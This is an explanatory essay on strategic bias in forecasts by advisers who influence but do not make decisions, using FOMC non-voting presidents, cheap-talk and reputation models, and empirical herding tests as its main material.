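# Strategic bias in forecasts by advisers who influence a decision but do not make it

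## What an adviser's forecast is and why it may not be sincere

A forecast is strategically biased when the forecaster deliberately reports something other than what she believes in order to influence a decision. Forecasters are tempted to do this when they care about the decision, have no say in it beyond their forecast, and know that the people deciding will read it.

Some participants in meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, can influence its decisions but have no vote. In October 2026 the committee voted 10–2 to leave rates alone, with Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack dissenting because they wanted another quarter-point rise, according to *聯準會3大重點* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The benchmark rate stayed between 3.75% and 4%, with a rise in December still possible, according to Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem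 remains*. A regional Federal Reserve Bank president who has no vote this year, because most regional presidents vote in rotation, might agree with the dissenters. She still attends the meetings and takes part in the discussion, as Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser (2022) explain in *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions*. She can't dissent, but she is asked to forecast inflation for a summary the Federal Reserve publishes four times a year. The summary covers what all participants, voters or not, expect for growth, unemployment and inflation, and the interest rate they think appropriate, according to the Federal Reserve's *What is the Summary of Economic Projections?*

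Suppose an adviser who favors a rate rise believes inflation will be 3%. If she writes 3.4% and her colleagues take the number seriously, the case for a rise gets a little stronger. She seems to risk little, since inflation forecasts are often wrong and a jump in oil prices could explain an error of 0.4 points. Her number wouldn't look strange either. Eighteen people submitted projections in June 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives a median of 3.6% for that year's inflation and a range from 2.7% to 4.1%. Without the three highest and the three lowest, the projections lay between 3.5% and 3.7%. At least one person projected 4.1%, and a reader of the table cannot tell whether that person believed it.

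A decision right is the formal authority to choose the action, which here is a vote on interest rates. An adviser gives a forecast or assessment that informs a decision but has no decision right over it, so our regional president is an adviser this year and may not be one next year. The consensus forecast is the mean or median of the group's forecasts, and it is the baseline for measuring each person's deviation. Central bank watchers call an official who prefers higher rates a hawk and one who prefers lower rates a dove.

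This also happens outside central banks. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives two workplace examples. An expert from one division of a company misreports the demand for certain products so that her division gets research money. A member of a hiring committee has a favourite, so he misstates the odds that a candidate will take a rival offer, because those odds affect who gets an offer first. Staff who assess an AI model for the executives deciding whether to release it may be in a similar position.

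### Forecasts and recommendations

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a recommendation is a claim about what to do. Basing a recommendation on a forecast requires a value judgment, such as how much unemployment is worth accepting to lower inflation by half a point. Two officials who both forecast 3% inflation can therefore still disagree about interest rates. In *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) start with the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company could ask an expert to predict how each investment would turn out or to recommend one.

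An adviser who prefers one option has a reason to distort the forecast in its favour rather than recommend it openly. Boutilier's running example is the mayor of a small town, who must hold a ceremony in either the park or a banquet hall and will rent the hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold. The weather forecaster has a relative who owns the hall. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the forecaster's real estimate is 40%. The mayor may wonder why he cares about the venue if he tells her to rent the hall, but if he reports a 60% chance of rain, she will rent it and believe she made the decision herself.

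The forecast works better than a recommendation because it sounds like a factual report from an expert. The mayor can reject a recommendation simply because she doesn't like it, but to reject a forecast she more or less needs another forecast. It's also hard to show afterwards that the forecaster was insincere, since a dry Saturday doesn't refute a 60% chance of rain.

All of this depends on the listener not knowing, or not thinking about, what the adviser wants. A mayor who has heard about the relative will discount the 60%, and the forecaster may then expect her to do so. Boutilier points out that such mutual second-guessing generally leaves the decision maker unsure what the adviser believes.

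FOMC participants submit the interest rate they think appropriate along with their inflation forecast. The Federal Reserve's June table, for example, shows that someone wanted a rate of about 4.4% by the end of 2026. An inflation forecast can't do much to hide a stated preference, but it can justify one. Wanting a 4.4% rate seems odd if you expect 2% inflation, but quite sensible if you expect 4%.

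### What else could produce the same number

Suppose a researcher finds that officials who want higher rates also forecast higher inflation. Strategic bias would produce that pattern, but so would honest disagreement, which is harder to rule out. An official who remembers the high inflation of her youth might forecast 3.5% when her colleagues forecast 3%, and want higher rates because of that forecast. *The Making of Hawks and Doves* (Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, 2017) gives this explanation some support by connecting FOMC members' leanings to the inflation they have lived through. Any sensible official who expects more inflation will also tend to want higher rates, so we should expect some correlation between forecasts and preferences even if every official forecasts sincerely.

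Wishful or motivated belief differs from insincerity. An official who has argued for higher rates all year may give full weight to every bad price report, dismiss the good ones, and end up sincerely expecting 3.5% inflation. She reports what she believes, but the evidence doesn't support her belief. The decision maker gets the same inflated number as from an adviser who misreports her belief, but a penalty for lying would not correct the sincere forecast.

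Forecasters also care about their professional reputations. One who believes 3% might announce 3.6% because being the only person to get it right would greatly improve her reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, show that forecasts end up too far apart when forecasters compete in a winner-take-all contest. Economists call this anti-herding, which means reporting a number further from the consensus than one's own belief. A forecaster who is afraid of looking foolish may instead herd, moving her number towards everyone else's. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, include reputation, competition over accuracy and bias as separate motives in a single model, and a real forecaster could easily have all three. The direction of a forecaster's errors helps to tell these motives apart. A hawk with strategic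 bias should err high much more often than low, whereas a forecaster who wants to stand out has no particular reason to err in the direction that supports the policy she likes.

An adviser may also tell the decision maker what she wants to hear. An analyst who expects 3% reports 2.5% because the chair has made it clear that she wants to leave rates alone. This comes closest to strategic bias because the analyst deliberately reports something other than what he believes, but he does so to suit the chair's preference and may have none of his own. If the adviser and the decision maker want the same thing, the forecasts alone won't show whose preference the adviser meant to serve.

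### Conditional forecasts

Even a sincere official may have more than one forecast for next year's inflation. She might expect 3% if interest rates stay the same and 2.5% if they rise. A forecast that depends on an assumed course of action is called a conditional forecast. It causes confusion when people repeat the number without the assumption.

FOMC projections are conditional in an awkward way, especially because each participant assumes her own "appropriate monetary policy". The Federal Reserve defines this as the future path of policy that she thinks is most likely to produce the outcomes that best satisfy her own interpretation of its mandate of maximum employment and price stability. These assumed paths differ a good deal. In the June round, the interest rates assumed for the end of 2026 ranged from 3.4% to 4.4%.

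Suppose a hawk and a dove agree completely on how the economy works, including that inflation will be 3% without a rate rise and 2.5% with one. If both follow the instructions, the hawk assumes the rise she wants and forecasts 2.5%, while the dove assumes no rise and forecasts 3%. The hawk's inflation forecast is lower even though both forecasts are sincere.

Suppose the hawk writes 3% instead. She might be exaggerating by half a point to alarm her colleagues. Or she might have noticed that the committee isn't going to raise rates, and forecast the inflation she expects as a result. Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate monetary policy and forecast disagreement at the FOMC*, argues for the second explanation. He matched individual forecasts with votes over fourteen years and found that members who voted for higher rates than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment.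 That is roughly what we'd expect if they were describing an economy that didn't get the tightening they wanted, and he concludes that they probably don't exaggerate. His explanation requires members to depart from at least the spirit of the instructions, but the form's definition is loose enough that they may well do so.

### What a convincing test needs

To isolate strategic bias, a researcher needs to know which action the adviser prefers, what a reasonable baseline forecast would have been, what happened, and how forecasts change when the right to decide passes to someone else.

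A researcher has to infer the adviser's preference from something other than the forecast, or the argument is circular. Schultefrankenfeld calculates each voter's preferred interest rate by adding the change they voted for to the rate before the meeting. This method doesn't work for years when an official has no vote, so a researcher would have to rely on what she said in meetings and speeches, or on how she voted in other years.

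The consensus forecast is the obvious baseline. Schultefrankenfeld uses the most common forecast, reasoning that it best represents the majority who won the vote, and also tries the mean, the median and the midpoint of the range. With any of these measures, if most of the group biases its forecasts in the same direction, the baseline moves too and the forecasts look more honest than they are.

The eventual outcome shows whether a deviation from the consensus was a mistake. A hawk who forecast 3.5% inflation against a consensus of 3% may have known something others didn't, and if inflation comes in at 3.5% she deserves credit. One year's error isn't enough to show bias, so the researcher has to look for repeated errors that favour the adviser's preferred policy. Conditional forecasts are harder to score. If an official forecast 3% assuming no rate rise, and the committee then raised rates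 and inflation came in at 2.5%, that doesn't make her forecast wrong, because the situation it assumed never occurred.

Outcomes also can't separate strategy from wishful thinking, since both produce errors in the same direction. A record of what the adviser privately believed would settle it, but committees don't normally collect one. The next best thing is a change in who holds the decision right. If her belief is honest, or even wishful, losing a vote gives her no obvious reason to change it, whereas someone who uses forecasts to make up for a missing vote should shade them more when the vote is gone. In symbols, the comparison looks something like this:

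f − c = a + b·h + d·n + g·(h × n) + error

Here f is the official's inflation forecast and c is the consensus. The variable h is how much higher she wants the interest rate than the level the committee chose (negative for a dove), and n is 1 when she has no vote and 0 when she has one. The coefficient d allows for non-voters forecasting higher or lower whatever their policy preference. The coefficient b captures any link between hawkish views and high forecasts that exists regardless of voting, which should include most honest disagreement and wishful thinking. The coefficient g measures the extra tilt towards the preferred policy among people without a vote, and it should be positive if they are using their forecasts as a substitute for voting. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, reports this kind of pattern, with non-voters forecasting more inflation than the consensus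 if they favour tighter policy and less if they favour looser policy.

A positive g would still leave some doubt, because losing a vote may change more than the incentive to exaggerate. Ehrmann and colleagues suggested that regional presidents might respond to a year without a vote by working harder at persuasion to compensate, or by putting in less effort because it is less likely to succeed. Evidence from speeches and meeting contributions from 1994 to 2013 mostly favoured the second possibility. It doesn't show what happens to forecasts, but it suggests another innocent explanation. A president who prepares less may fall back on her old convictions, and her forecasts may drift towards numbers that support her preferred policy without any intent to sway the decision.

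Members of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington always vote, so comparing all voters' forecasts with non-voters' is partly a comparison between governors and regional presidents, who may differ for reasons unrelated to voting. Comparing the same president's forecasts in years with and without a vote avoids this problem. Votes rotate among presidents on a fixed schedule, so a president's opinions don't affect when she gets one. Ehrmann and colleagues note that the earlier studies comparing voters with non-voters, including Tillmann's, didn't make this same-person comparison.

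## What theory predicts when the forecaster cares about the decision

A researcher who compares the same president's forecasts in years with and without a vote still needs to know what difference to expect. It isn't clear why an official who wants higher rates would forecast too much inflation, since her colleagues have heard her argue for higher rates all year and can discount her forecasts.

The classic model of this problem comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it when she hears it.

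### An adviser with a known bias

In the simplest version of the model, an adviser observes a number m, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision maker, say a committee chair, doesn't observe m. She chooses an action y and wants it to match m, so her loss is (y − m)². The adviser wants y to exceed m by an amount b, which both of them know, so his loss is (y − m − b)². Because the losses are squared, large misses count for much more than small ones.

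Let 0 stand for 2% inflation and 1 for 4%. The chair wants a policy suited to the inflation that is coming. If b is 0.05, the adviser wants a policy suited to inflation 0.1 percentage points higher, which makes her a very mild hawk.

Suppose the chair believes whatever the adviser reports. When m is 0.40, the adviser gets exactly what she wants by reporting 0.45. The chair anticipates this and subtracts 0.05 from every report. The adviser then adds 0.10, the chair subtracts 0.10, and so on. No correction ends this cycle, because whenever the chair can work out m exactly from the report, an adviser who sees 0.40 does better by sending the report she would have sent at 0.45. Full honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium, which is a situation where neither person gains by changing only her own behavior.

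Vague messages can still be credible, because exaggerating with them would move the decision further than the adviser wants. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.4. The chair picks the midpoint of the reported range, so "low" produces an action of 0.2 and "high" an action of 0.7. An adviser who sees 0.3 wants an action of 0.35. Because 0.2 is closer to that than 0.7 is, she truthfully says "low".

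The dividing lines have to fall where the adviser is indifferent between the messages on either side. Call three neighboring boundaries p, q and r. The chair responds to the lower message with (p + q)/2 and to the upper one with (q + r)/2. An adviser who sees exactly q wants q + b, so q + b must lie halfway between those two actions:

q + b = (p + 2q + r)/4, which rearranges to r − q = (q − p) + 4b

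Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 when b is 0.05. With three ranges, the widths are L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so L is about 0.13 and the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47. With four ranges, the widths would add up to 4L + 1.2 and L would have to be negative, so this adviser can send at most three messages. Dean (2017) does the same algebra in his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, but puts the bias on the receiver's side, so his boundaries are the mirror image of these.

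The adviser can say that inflation will be between 2% and 2.27%, between 2.27% and 2.93%, or between 2.93% and 4%. The lowest range is the most precise. A hawk who says inflation will be very low is speaking against her own interest, so the chair can take her more literally. When she says inflation will be high, the chair learns little except that it's probably above 3%.

The adviser can't mislead the chair on average. The chair responds to each message with the action that is right on average for the cases in which the adviser sends it, so over many decisions policy is neither too tight nor too loose. But the chair does lose detail. Her typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.25 points of inflation, compared with about 0.58 without an adviser. An error of 0.25 points is large, given that the adviser knows the answer and disagrees with the chair by only 0.1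 points.

The adviser loses too. If she could bind herself to tell the exact truth, policy would always be 0.05 lower than she'd like, and her average squared loss on the 0-to-1 scale would be 0.0025. In the three-message equilibrium, her loss is about 0.018. She can't prove that she is honest, though even a purely selfish adviser would like to be able to.

The adviser can convey more detail when the disagreement is smaller. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages and a bias of 0.1 allows up to two, while at 0.25 or more the adviser can't credibly convey anything. Crawford and Sobel prove the general result that communication becomes more informative, in a specific sense, as the two sides' preferences get closer. This result assumes that both sides coordinate on the equilibrium with the most messages, which is also the best one for both of them before the adviser learns m. They may not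 do so, because there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser talks at random and the chair ignores her.

The adviser can do all this without printing an inflated number. As Dean points out, the signals have no meaning of their own, so the names of football teams would work just as well. A hawk and her colleagues could understand "3.5%" to mean "somewhere in the top range". Inflation would then average about 3.5% in the years when she wrote it, and a researcher would find no bias in her forecasts even though she was withholding most of what she knew. The theory predicts forecasts that are too high on average only if we add something, such as a listener who doesn't correct for the bias or an adviser who is worse off if she strays far from the truth.

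### When the listener doesn't know the bias

If the chair thinks the adviser has no stake in the decision, she takes the report at face value. The adviser then adds 0.05 to every report and always gets the policy the adviser prefers. Boutilier's unsuspecting mayor is in the same position as the chair.

The chair may be better off trusting the adviser. She then acts on a number that is a tenth of a point too high, whereas the chair who knew about the bias typically missed by a quarter of a point. Trusting a mildly biased expert in effect lets the expert make the decision, and when the two disagree only slightly, that can do less harm than the loss of detail caused by mutual suspicion. In this example, trust remains the better policy until the adviser wants inflation treated as nearly 0.6 points higher than it is.

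More often, a decision maker suspects that some of her advisers are biased but doesn't know which. Suppose half of them report what they believe and half add 0.2 points. If she can't tell them apart and has little other information, her best option is to subtract 0.1 from every forecast. The adjusted forecasts then match the advisers' beliefs on average, but each exaggerator's is 0.1 too high and each honest adviser's is 0.1 too low. An honest adviser who notices this discount has a reason to start adding 0.1 to convey her real view.

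### Partial influence and the cost of losing credibility

A committee member who publishes forecasts for years has reasons not to exaggerate. Colleagues remember who was badly wrong, and some people dislike lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical work instead assumes either that advisers can withhold information but can't lie, or that they can make unverifiable claims without penalty, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

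A small model with a credibility cost shows why the amount of influence matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose an adviser's honest forecast equals the consensus, and she wants the decision maker's estimate to be d points higher. She reports the consensus plus an exaggeration x. The decision maker puts weight w on her report and the rest on the consensus, so her estimate rises by w·x. The adviser pays a credibility cost of k times the square of her misreport, and she chooses x to make this total as small as possible:

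(w·x − d)² + k·x²

The first part is her unhappiness with the estimate and the second is the cost to her credibility. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w·d / (k + w²)

With d = 0.5 and k = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Weight on her report (w) | Exaggeration in points (x) | Effect on the estimate in points (w·x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.22 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
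| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

An adviser exaggerates most when her influence is intermediate, at the point where w equals the square root of k. With less influence, she would lose credibility without changing the decision much. With more, a modest misreport already gets her most of what she wants. Her effect on the decision keeps growing with influence, though, so advisers above this point do more damage even though they exaggerate less.

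The exaggerations in the table are unrealistically large. Adding 1.12 points to the median inflation projection of June 2026 would give a number well above the highest anyone submitted. A larger k reduces the exaggeration and changes the level of influence at which it peaks. When k is 1 or more, exaggeration rises with influence over the whole range.

The peak also depends on the decision maker not adjusting for exaggeration. If the decision maker correctly anticipates the exaggeration and subtracts it, the adviser's best choice becomes w·d/k, which keeps growing with w. The adviser then gains nothing by exaggerating but can't stop, because the decision maker would subtract the usual amount from an honest forecast and underestimate the inflation the adviser expects. We can be fairly confident that an adviser without influence has little reason to exaggerate, but the effect of high influence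 depends on how well the decision maker anticipates the exaggeration.

Someone who makes the decision herself doesn't need to influence it through a forecast. A mayor who prefers the hall can rent it, and has no reason to lie to herself about the chance of rain. An FOMC voter falls somewhere between the mayor and a pure adviser. She has one vote out of twelve and must persuade the others, so she still has a reason to exaggerate.

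For the same reason, the theory doesn't settle whether she exaggerates more or less after losing her vote. If she used to get part of what she wanted by voting, she now has more left to achieve through persuasion, so d is larger and her exaggeration rises in proportion. But her colleagues may also pay less attention to her once she can't vote. If her weight falls from 0.5 to 0.22, she exaggerates more, but if it falls from 0.22 to 0.10, she exaggerates less. The usual prediction of more bias without a vote assumes that persuasion substitutes for voting and that her colleagues keep listening to her.

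### Forecasters who care about their reputation

Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave policy preferences out of their model. Their forecasters share public information, which gives them all the same starting estimate (the prior), and each also receives a private signal. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the prior and the signal. If the two are equally precise, each gets half the weight, so a forecaster with a prior of 3% and a signal of 4% honestly forecasts 3.5%.

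Now suppose she wants people to think she has good information. Once the outcome is known, they work backwards from her forecast to the signal she must have received and check how close it was to the outcome. If she reports 3.5% and they think she's honest, they infer a signal of 4%. But her best guess for inflation is 3.5%, so she wants them to infer a signal of 3.5%. An honest forecaster with that signal would report 3.25%, so she reports 3.25%. This reduces the weight on her private signal from 0.50 to 0.25.

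This shading towards the prior works only on an audience that expects honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once people expect shading, forecasts become coarse instead. In one equilibrium the forecaster reveals only whether her signal was above or below the prior. If the standard deviations of the prior and of the signal's error are both one point, her forecast is in effect either 3.56% or 2.44%. A biased adviser's messages are similarly coarse, but this forecaster doesn't care what anyone does with her number, so a lack of detail is poor evidence of a policy motive.

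The direction of the bias also depends on what the forecaster knows about her own ability. The argument for shading toward the prior assumes that she knows no more about it than her audience does. A forecaster who knows she is good has a reason to show it by departing from the prior, since people with precise information move further from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a 2002 study by Lamont in which older forecasters tended to deviate more from the consensus. Regional Federal Reserve presidents are experienced, so concern for their reputations could easily push their forecasts away from the consensus.

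Competition more reliably pushes forecasts away from the consensus. In a winner-take-all contest, the forecaster closest to the outcome wins the prize and shares it with anyone equally close. Our forecaster has the best chance of being right if she reports 3.5%. A slightly higher report barely reduces that chance, but it noticeably reduces the number of people she would have to share with, because most forecasts cluster around 3%. In equilibrium, the weight on her private signal rises to about 0.62, and she reports 3.62%.

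The two motives produce different patterns of error. When forecasts are honest, their errors can't be predicted from the forecasts themselves. In a contest, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. When forecasters shade towards the prior, high forecasts tend not to be high enough, and low ones not low enough.

Marinovic and colleagues estimated the mixture of motives behind 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters put a weight of about 0.27 on their private information, twice the optimal 0.13, and the data were consistent with competition being their only motive. The estimate assumes that every forecaster starts from the same prior. Some of the apparent exaggeration may be disagreement about how to read public data, or overconfidence. Even so, private forecasters seem to stray too far from the consensus although they don't set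 interest rates, so the same pattern among FOMC members would not by itself show that they are trying to influence policy.

The same forecasts were also too low by an average of half a percentage point of growth. In the model, neither reputation nor competition makes forecasters too optimistic or too pessimistic on average. But an unexpected event after they all reported can make a whole group's forecasts wrong in the same direction, so an average error doesn't show that anyone wanted to influence policy.

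When Marinovic and colleagues add a reward for biasing the forecast in one direction, the forecast shifts that way by a constant amount, regardless of the forecaster's private signal. The shift is larger when the forecaster's private information is more precise and smaller when public information is more precise. Strategic bias should therefore be easiest to find on questions where the adviser knows much that her audience can't look up.

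A forecaster who shifts every forecast by the same amount can appear to herd or anti-herd, although she is doing neither. Suppose the consensus is 3% and a hawk adds 0.3 points to whatever she believes. If she believes 2.6%, she reports 2.9%, which is closer to the consensus and looks like herding. If she believes 3.2%, she reports 3.5%, which is farther from the consensus and looks like anti-herding. A researcher who measures only the distance from the consensus would average the two cases and might well find no bias.

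Anonymity may help separate the motives. A forecaster whose name doesn't appear has no public reputation to protect and can't win a contest, which is why some surveys withhold names. A hawk can still push up an anonymous median. She may even push harder, because colleagues can't hold the misreport against her. In the illustration above, at a weight of 0.10, cutting k from 0.05 to 0.01 raises exaggeration from 0.83 points to 2.5. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in an anonymous survey were more spread out than the *Business Week* ones, which doesn't suggest that anonymity removes exaggeration. Industry experts say that forecasters often send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for the public, which complicates the test.

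### Subordinates who agree with the boss

Many advisers report to someone who decides their pay and promotion but may never learn the right answer. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this can lead a sensible employer's staff to agree with her. The blog post *Why Yes Men* summarizes the set-up. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter, and has a rough estimate. An employee can get a better one by working hard. The boss wants to reward hard work but can't observe it, and if nobody will ever learn the true value, she can only check how close the employee's answer is to hers.

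Comparing the employee's estimate with the boss's own is a reasonable check as long as he doesn't know what she thinks. Both are estimating the same quantity, so a careful answer will usually be closer to hers than a careless one. Once he gets a hint of her view, he can do better on the check by moving his estimate towards it. If his own work points to 4% and he gathers that she expects 3%, he might report 3.3%. The boss may take this as independent support for her estimate, even though it partly reflects her own opinion.

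An employee who shades his forecast towards his boss's belief will overstate inflation when the boss expects a lot of it and understate it when the boss expects little. An adviser with a policy preference exaggerates in the same direction whoever the boss is. If the bias changes direction when a boss with different views takes over, conformity is the better explanation.

Conformity also differs from shading towards the prior, though both make forecasts look timid. Ottaviani and Sørensen call the resemblance superficial and say the two effects essentially run in opposite directions. Their forecaster shades her forecast away from her private signal and towards what everyone already knew. Prendergast's employee shifts his report towards the benchmark his boss will use to judge him, so a boss with unusual opinions would pull it away from the consensus.

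Prendergast finds that a firm may do best by giving up incentive pay, because the reward that makes employees work harder also makes them less honest. He also finds that employees' urge to conform is likely to lead to more centralized decisions.

Advisers may also favor proposals that the decision maker is likely to approve. In *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), Che, Dessein and Kartik study an adviser who agrees with his boss about which projects are better but puts no value on her option to reject them all and do something else. For example, an engineer may want his company to build one of his projects, while the company might prefer to spend the money elsewhere. He may recommend the project that looks better to an outsider because it is more likely to be approved, even when both he and the company would be better off with another one.

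### Formal and real authority

So far, an adviser has been anyone who influences a decision without having the right to make it. But the person with that right may not control the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but she usually won't if she knows much less than he does and their aims aren't too far apart, because she might pick something worse.

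In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. If the boss succeeds, she picks her favorite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his favorite and she approves it. If neither succeeds, nothing happens. Suppose the boss is busy and has a 20% chance of finding out, while the subordinate has an 80% chance. The boss then gets her favorite 20% of the time and the subordinate gets his 64% of the time, even though he has no right to decide anything. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and having several superiors among the circumstances that shift real authority to subordinates.

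An adviser in this position can often get what he wants by recommending it, so he may have little need to distort a forecast. The temptation is greater for an adviser whose boss listens to him but also consults other people, like the one with a middling weight in the illustration.

Formal authority can also affect how much the adviser says. Aghion and Tirole find that when a subordinate's aims are far from his boss's, he may tell her less if she holds the decision right, because he worries about what she'll do with the information. When their aims are close, putting him under her authority can encourage him to share it. A biased adviser may therefore withhold information instead of exaggerating, and a researcher who has only his submitted forecasts won't see what he left out.

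Influence does not depend only on having a vote, which complicates the comparison between voters and non-voters. A respected president without a vote may affect the outcome more than a new member who has one, and losing a vote for a year may hardly change how closely colleagues listen to her. If her forecasts stay the same after she loses the vote, she may be honest, or voting may have made little difference to her influence.

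### Telling the motives apart

The table lists the predicted effect of each motive on an inflation forecast. The entry for reputation assumes that the audience takes forecasts at face value and that forecasters know no more about their own ability than the audience does.

| Motive | Where the report goes, compared with the forecaster's belief | Pattern of errors | What should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
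| Honest forecasting | Nowhere | The forecast doesn't predict its own error | New information |
| Wishful belief | Nowhere, but the belief itself leans towards the preferred policy | Repeated misses on the side that supports that policy | Evidence strong enough to change her mind |
| Strategic bias | Towards the number that supports the preferred policy | Repeated misses on the side that supports that policy | Gaining or losing the decision right, or the decision maker's attention |
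| Reputation | Towards the prior | High forecasts turn out not high enough, low ones not low enough | An audience that expects shading |
| Winning a contest | Away from the prior | High forecasts turn out too high, low ones too low | Removing the prize or the publicity |
| Conformity | Towards the boss's estimate | Errors resemble the boss's | A boss with different views, or one who keeps her views to herself |

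## Inflation forecasts by Federal Reserve officials without a vote

The fixed rotation of votes makes the FOMC useful for studying strategic bias. The committee has 12 votes when every seat is filled. The seven governors and the president of the New York Fed vote every year, and the other eleven regional presidents share the remaining four votes. Chicago and Cleveland alternate, and the other nine banks each get a vote every third year. Each year, seven presidents therefore submit forecasts only as advisers.

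### The individual forecasts

For a long time outsiders couldn't see which official had made which forecast. A 1979 law made the Federal Reserve report its forecasts to Congress, but the report gave only the highest number, the lowest, and a narrower range without the three highest and three lowest. David Romer, an economist at Berkeley, later compiled a data set of the individual forecasts with names, which at first covered 1992 to 1998. The Federal Reserve withholds individual forecasts for ten years, so later studies could add more years as the forecasts were released. The data set includes governors and presidents but not the chair.

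In those years officials forecast inflation, growth and unemployment twice a year. In February they made predictions for the current year, and in July they updated those and added predictions for the following year. Each official therefore made three forecasts of inflation for 1995, measured from the last quarter of 1994 to the last quarter of 1995, about 17, 10 and 5 months before the end of the year.

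*Forecast Disagreement Among FOMC Members* (Banternghansa and McCracken, 2009) counts 358 complete forecasts in the 1992–1998 data, but all of them concern only eight inflation figures, those for 1992 to 1999. If inflation surprises everyone in one year, dozens of forecasts are wrong at once, so the data contain much less information than 358 independent forecasts would.

The officials disagreed enough to make a test possible. Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, report that inflation forecasts ranged from 2.25% to 4% in February 1994, but such a wide range isn't typical. Eichler and Lähner, in *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members’ key macroeconomic forecasts*, study current-year forecasts from 1992 to 2004 and report a standard deviation of about 0.23 percentage points for presidents' inflation forecasts and 0.18 for governors'. Any exaggeration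 in these forecasts is probably a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

The way the Federal Reserve published the forecasts also limited the effect of exaggeration. Banternghansa and McCracken find that the Cleveland Fed's inflation forecast was among the three highest or three lowest about 79% of the time, and the St. Louis Fed's about 67% of the time. The narrower range excluded those forecasts, so they could affect only the extremes of the full range. A president who wanted to change policy with such a forecast was presumably trying to influence her colleagues, who would hear her describe her outlook at the meeting.

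### Hawks and doves without a vote

Tillmann finds that non-voting hawks forecast inflation above the consensus and non-voting doves forecast below it. Of the FOMC results, this one bears most directly on strategic bias, and he concludes that non-voters use their forecasts to influence policy. A wish to look bold would not by itself produce this pattern, but honest disagreement could, so it is important to compare non-voters with voters.

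Voters show a similar link between forecasts and preferences. Hawkish dissenters made high inflation forecasts, and Schultefrankenfeld found that voters who tightened their stance revised theirs upward. If hawks with a vote forecast inflation 0.2 percentage points above the consensus and hawks without one forecast it 0.3 points above, only the extra 0.1 could come from lacking a vote, and the other 0.2 would need an explanation that also applies to voters.

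It's also hard to tell which presidents were hawks, because committee members rarely dissented in the 1990s. Banternghansa and McCracken count seven dissents among 143 votes at the July meetings from 1992 to 1998 and none at the February meetings. A president who never dissented could be a mild hawk, a mild dove or neither. Random errors in classifying presidents would tend to hide a real difference between hawks and doves.

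Tillmann's result is about deviations from the consensus, which aren't necessarily errors. To call a non-voting hawk's forecasts exaggerated, we also need to know whether they tend to be higher than actual inflation.

### Measuring exaggeration

Rülke and Tillmann check the forecasts against outcomes with a test that Bernhardt and two colleagues published in 2006. Suppose the consensus is 3% and an official forecasts 3.4%. If 3.4% is her true median estimate, inflation should come in below it about half the time. If she believes 3.2% and has added 0.2 points, inflation will come in below 3.4% more than half the time. Likewise, if she forecasts 2.6% and inflation repeatedly comes in higher, she has probably gone too low.

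The test takes all the forecasts above the consensus and finds the share that turned out too high. It then takes all the forecasts below the consensus and finds the share that turned out too low. The average of the two shares is a number called S:

S = ½ × (share of high forecasts that were too high + share of low forecasts that were too low)

Forecasts that match the outcome exactly don't count. An S of 0.5 means no bias in either direction, a higher S means anti-herding, and a lower S means herding. Rülke and Tillmann leave each official's own forecast out of the consensus they test it against, so that it can't pull the consensus towards it.

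Averaging the two shares protects the test from surprises that affect every forecast. If inflation falls unexpectedly, for example, every forecast for the year may turn out too high. All the forecasts above the consensus then missed in the direction away from it, and none of those below it did. The shares are 1 and 0, so their average, S, is still 0.5.

The same feature prevents the test from detecting a bias that everyone shares. If every non-voter were a hawk and added 0.3 points to her forecast, S would stay near 0.5, because high forecasts would be too high more often and low forecasts would be too low less often. Strategic bias raises S only if hawks and doves exaggerate in opposite directions or some officials exaggerate more than others.

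Rülke and Tillmann's results are below. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and the last two rows combine all three forecast horizons.

| Group | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials, 5 quarters ahead | 0.65 (0.57–0.73) | 0.53 (0.45–0.60) | 0.50 (0.42–0.58) |
| All officials, 3 quarters ahead | 0.65 (0.58–0.73) | 0.53 (0.45–0.60) | 0.54 (0.46–0.62) |
| All officials, 1 quarter ahead | 0.61 (0.53–0.69) | 0.53 (0.45–0.60) | 0.63 (0.54–0.71) |
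| "Voters" | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.53 (0.46–0.61) | 0.55 (0.47–0.62) |
| "Non-voters" | 0.64 (0.59–0.70) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.56 (0.50–0.62) |

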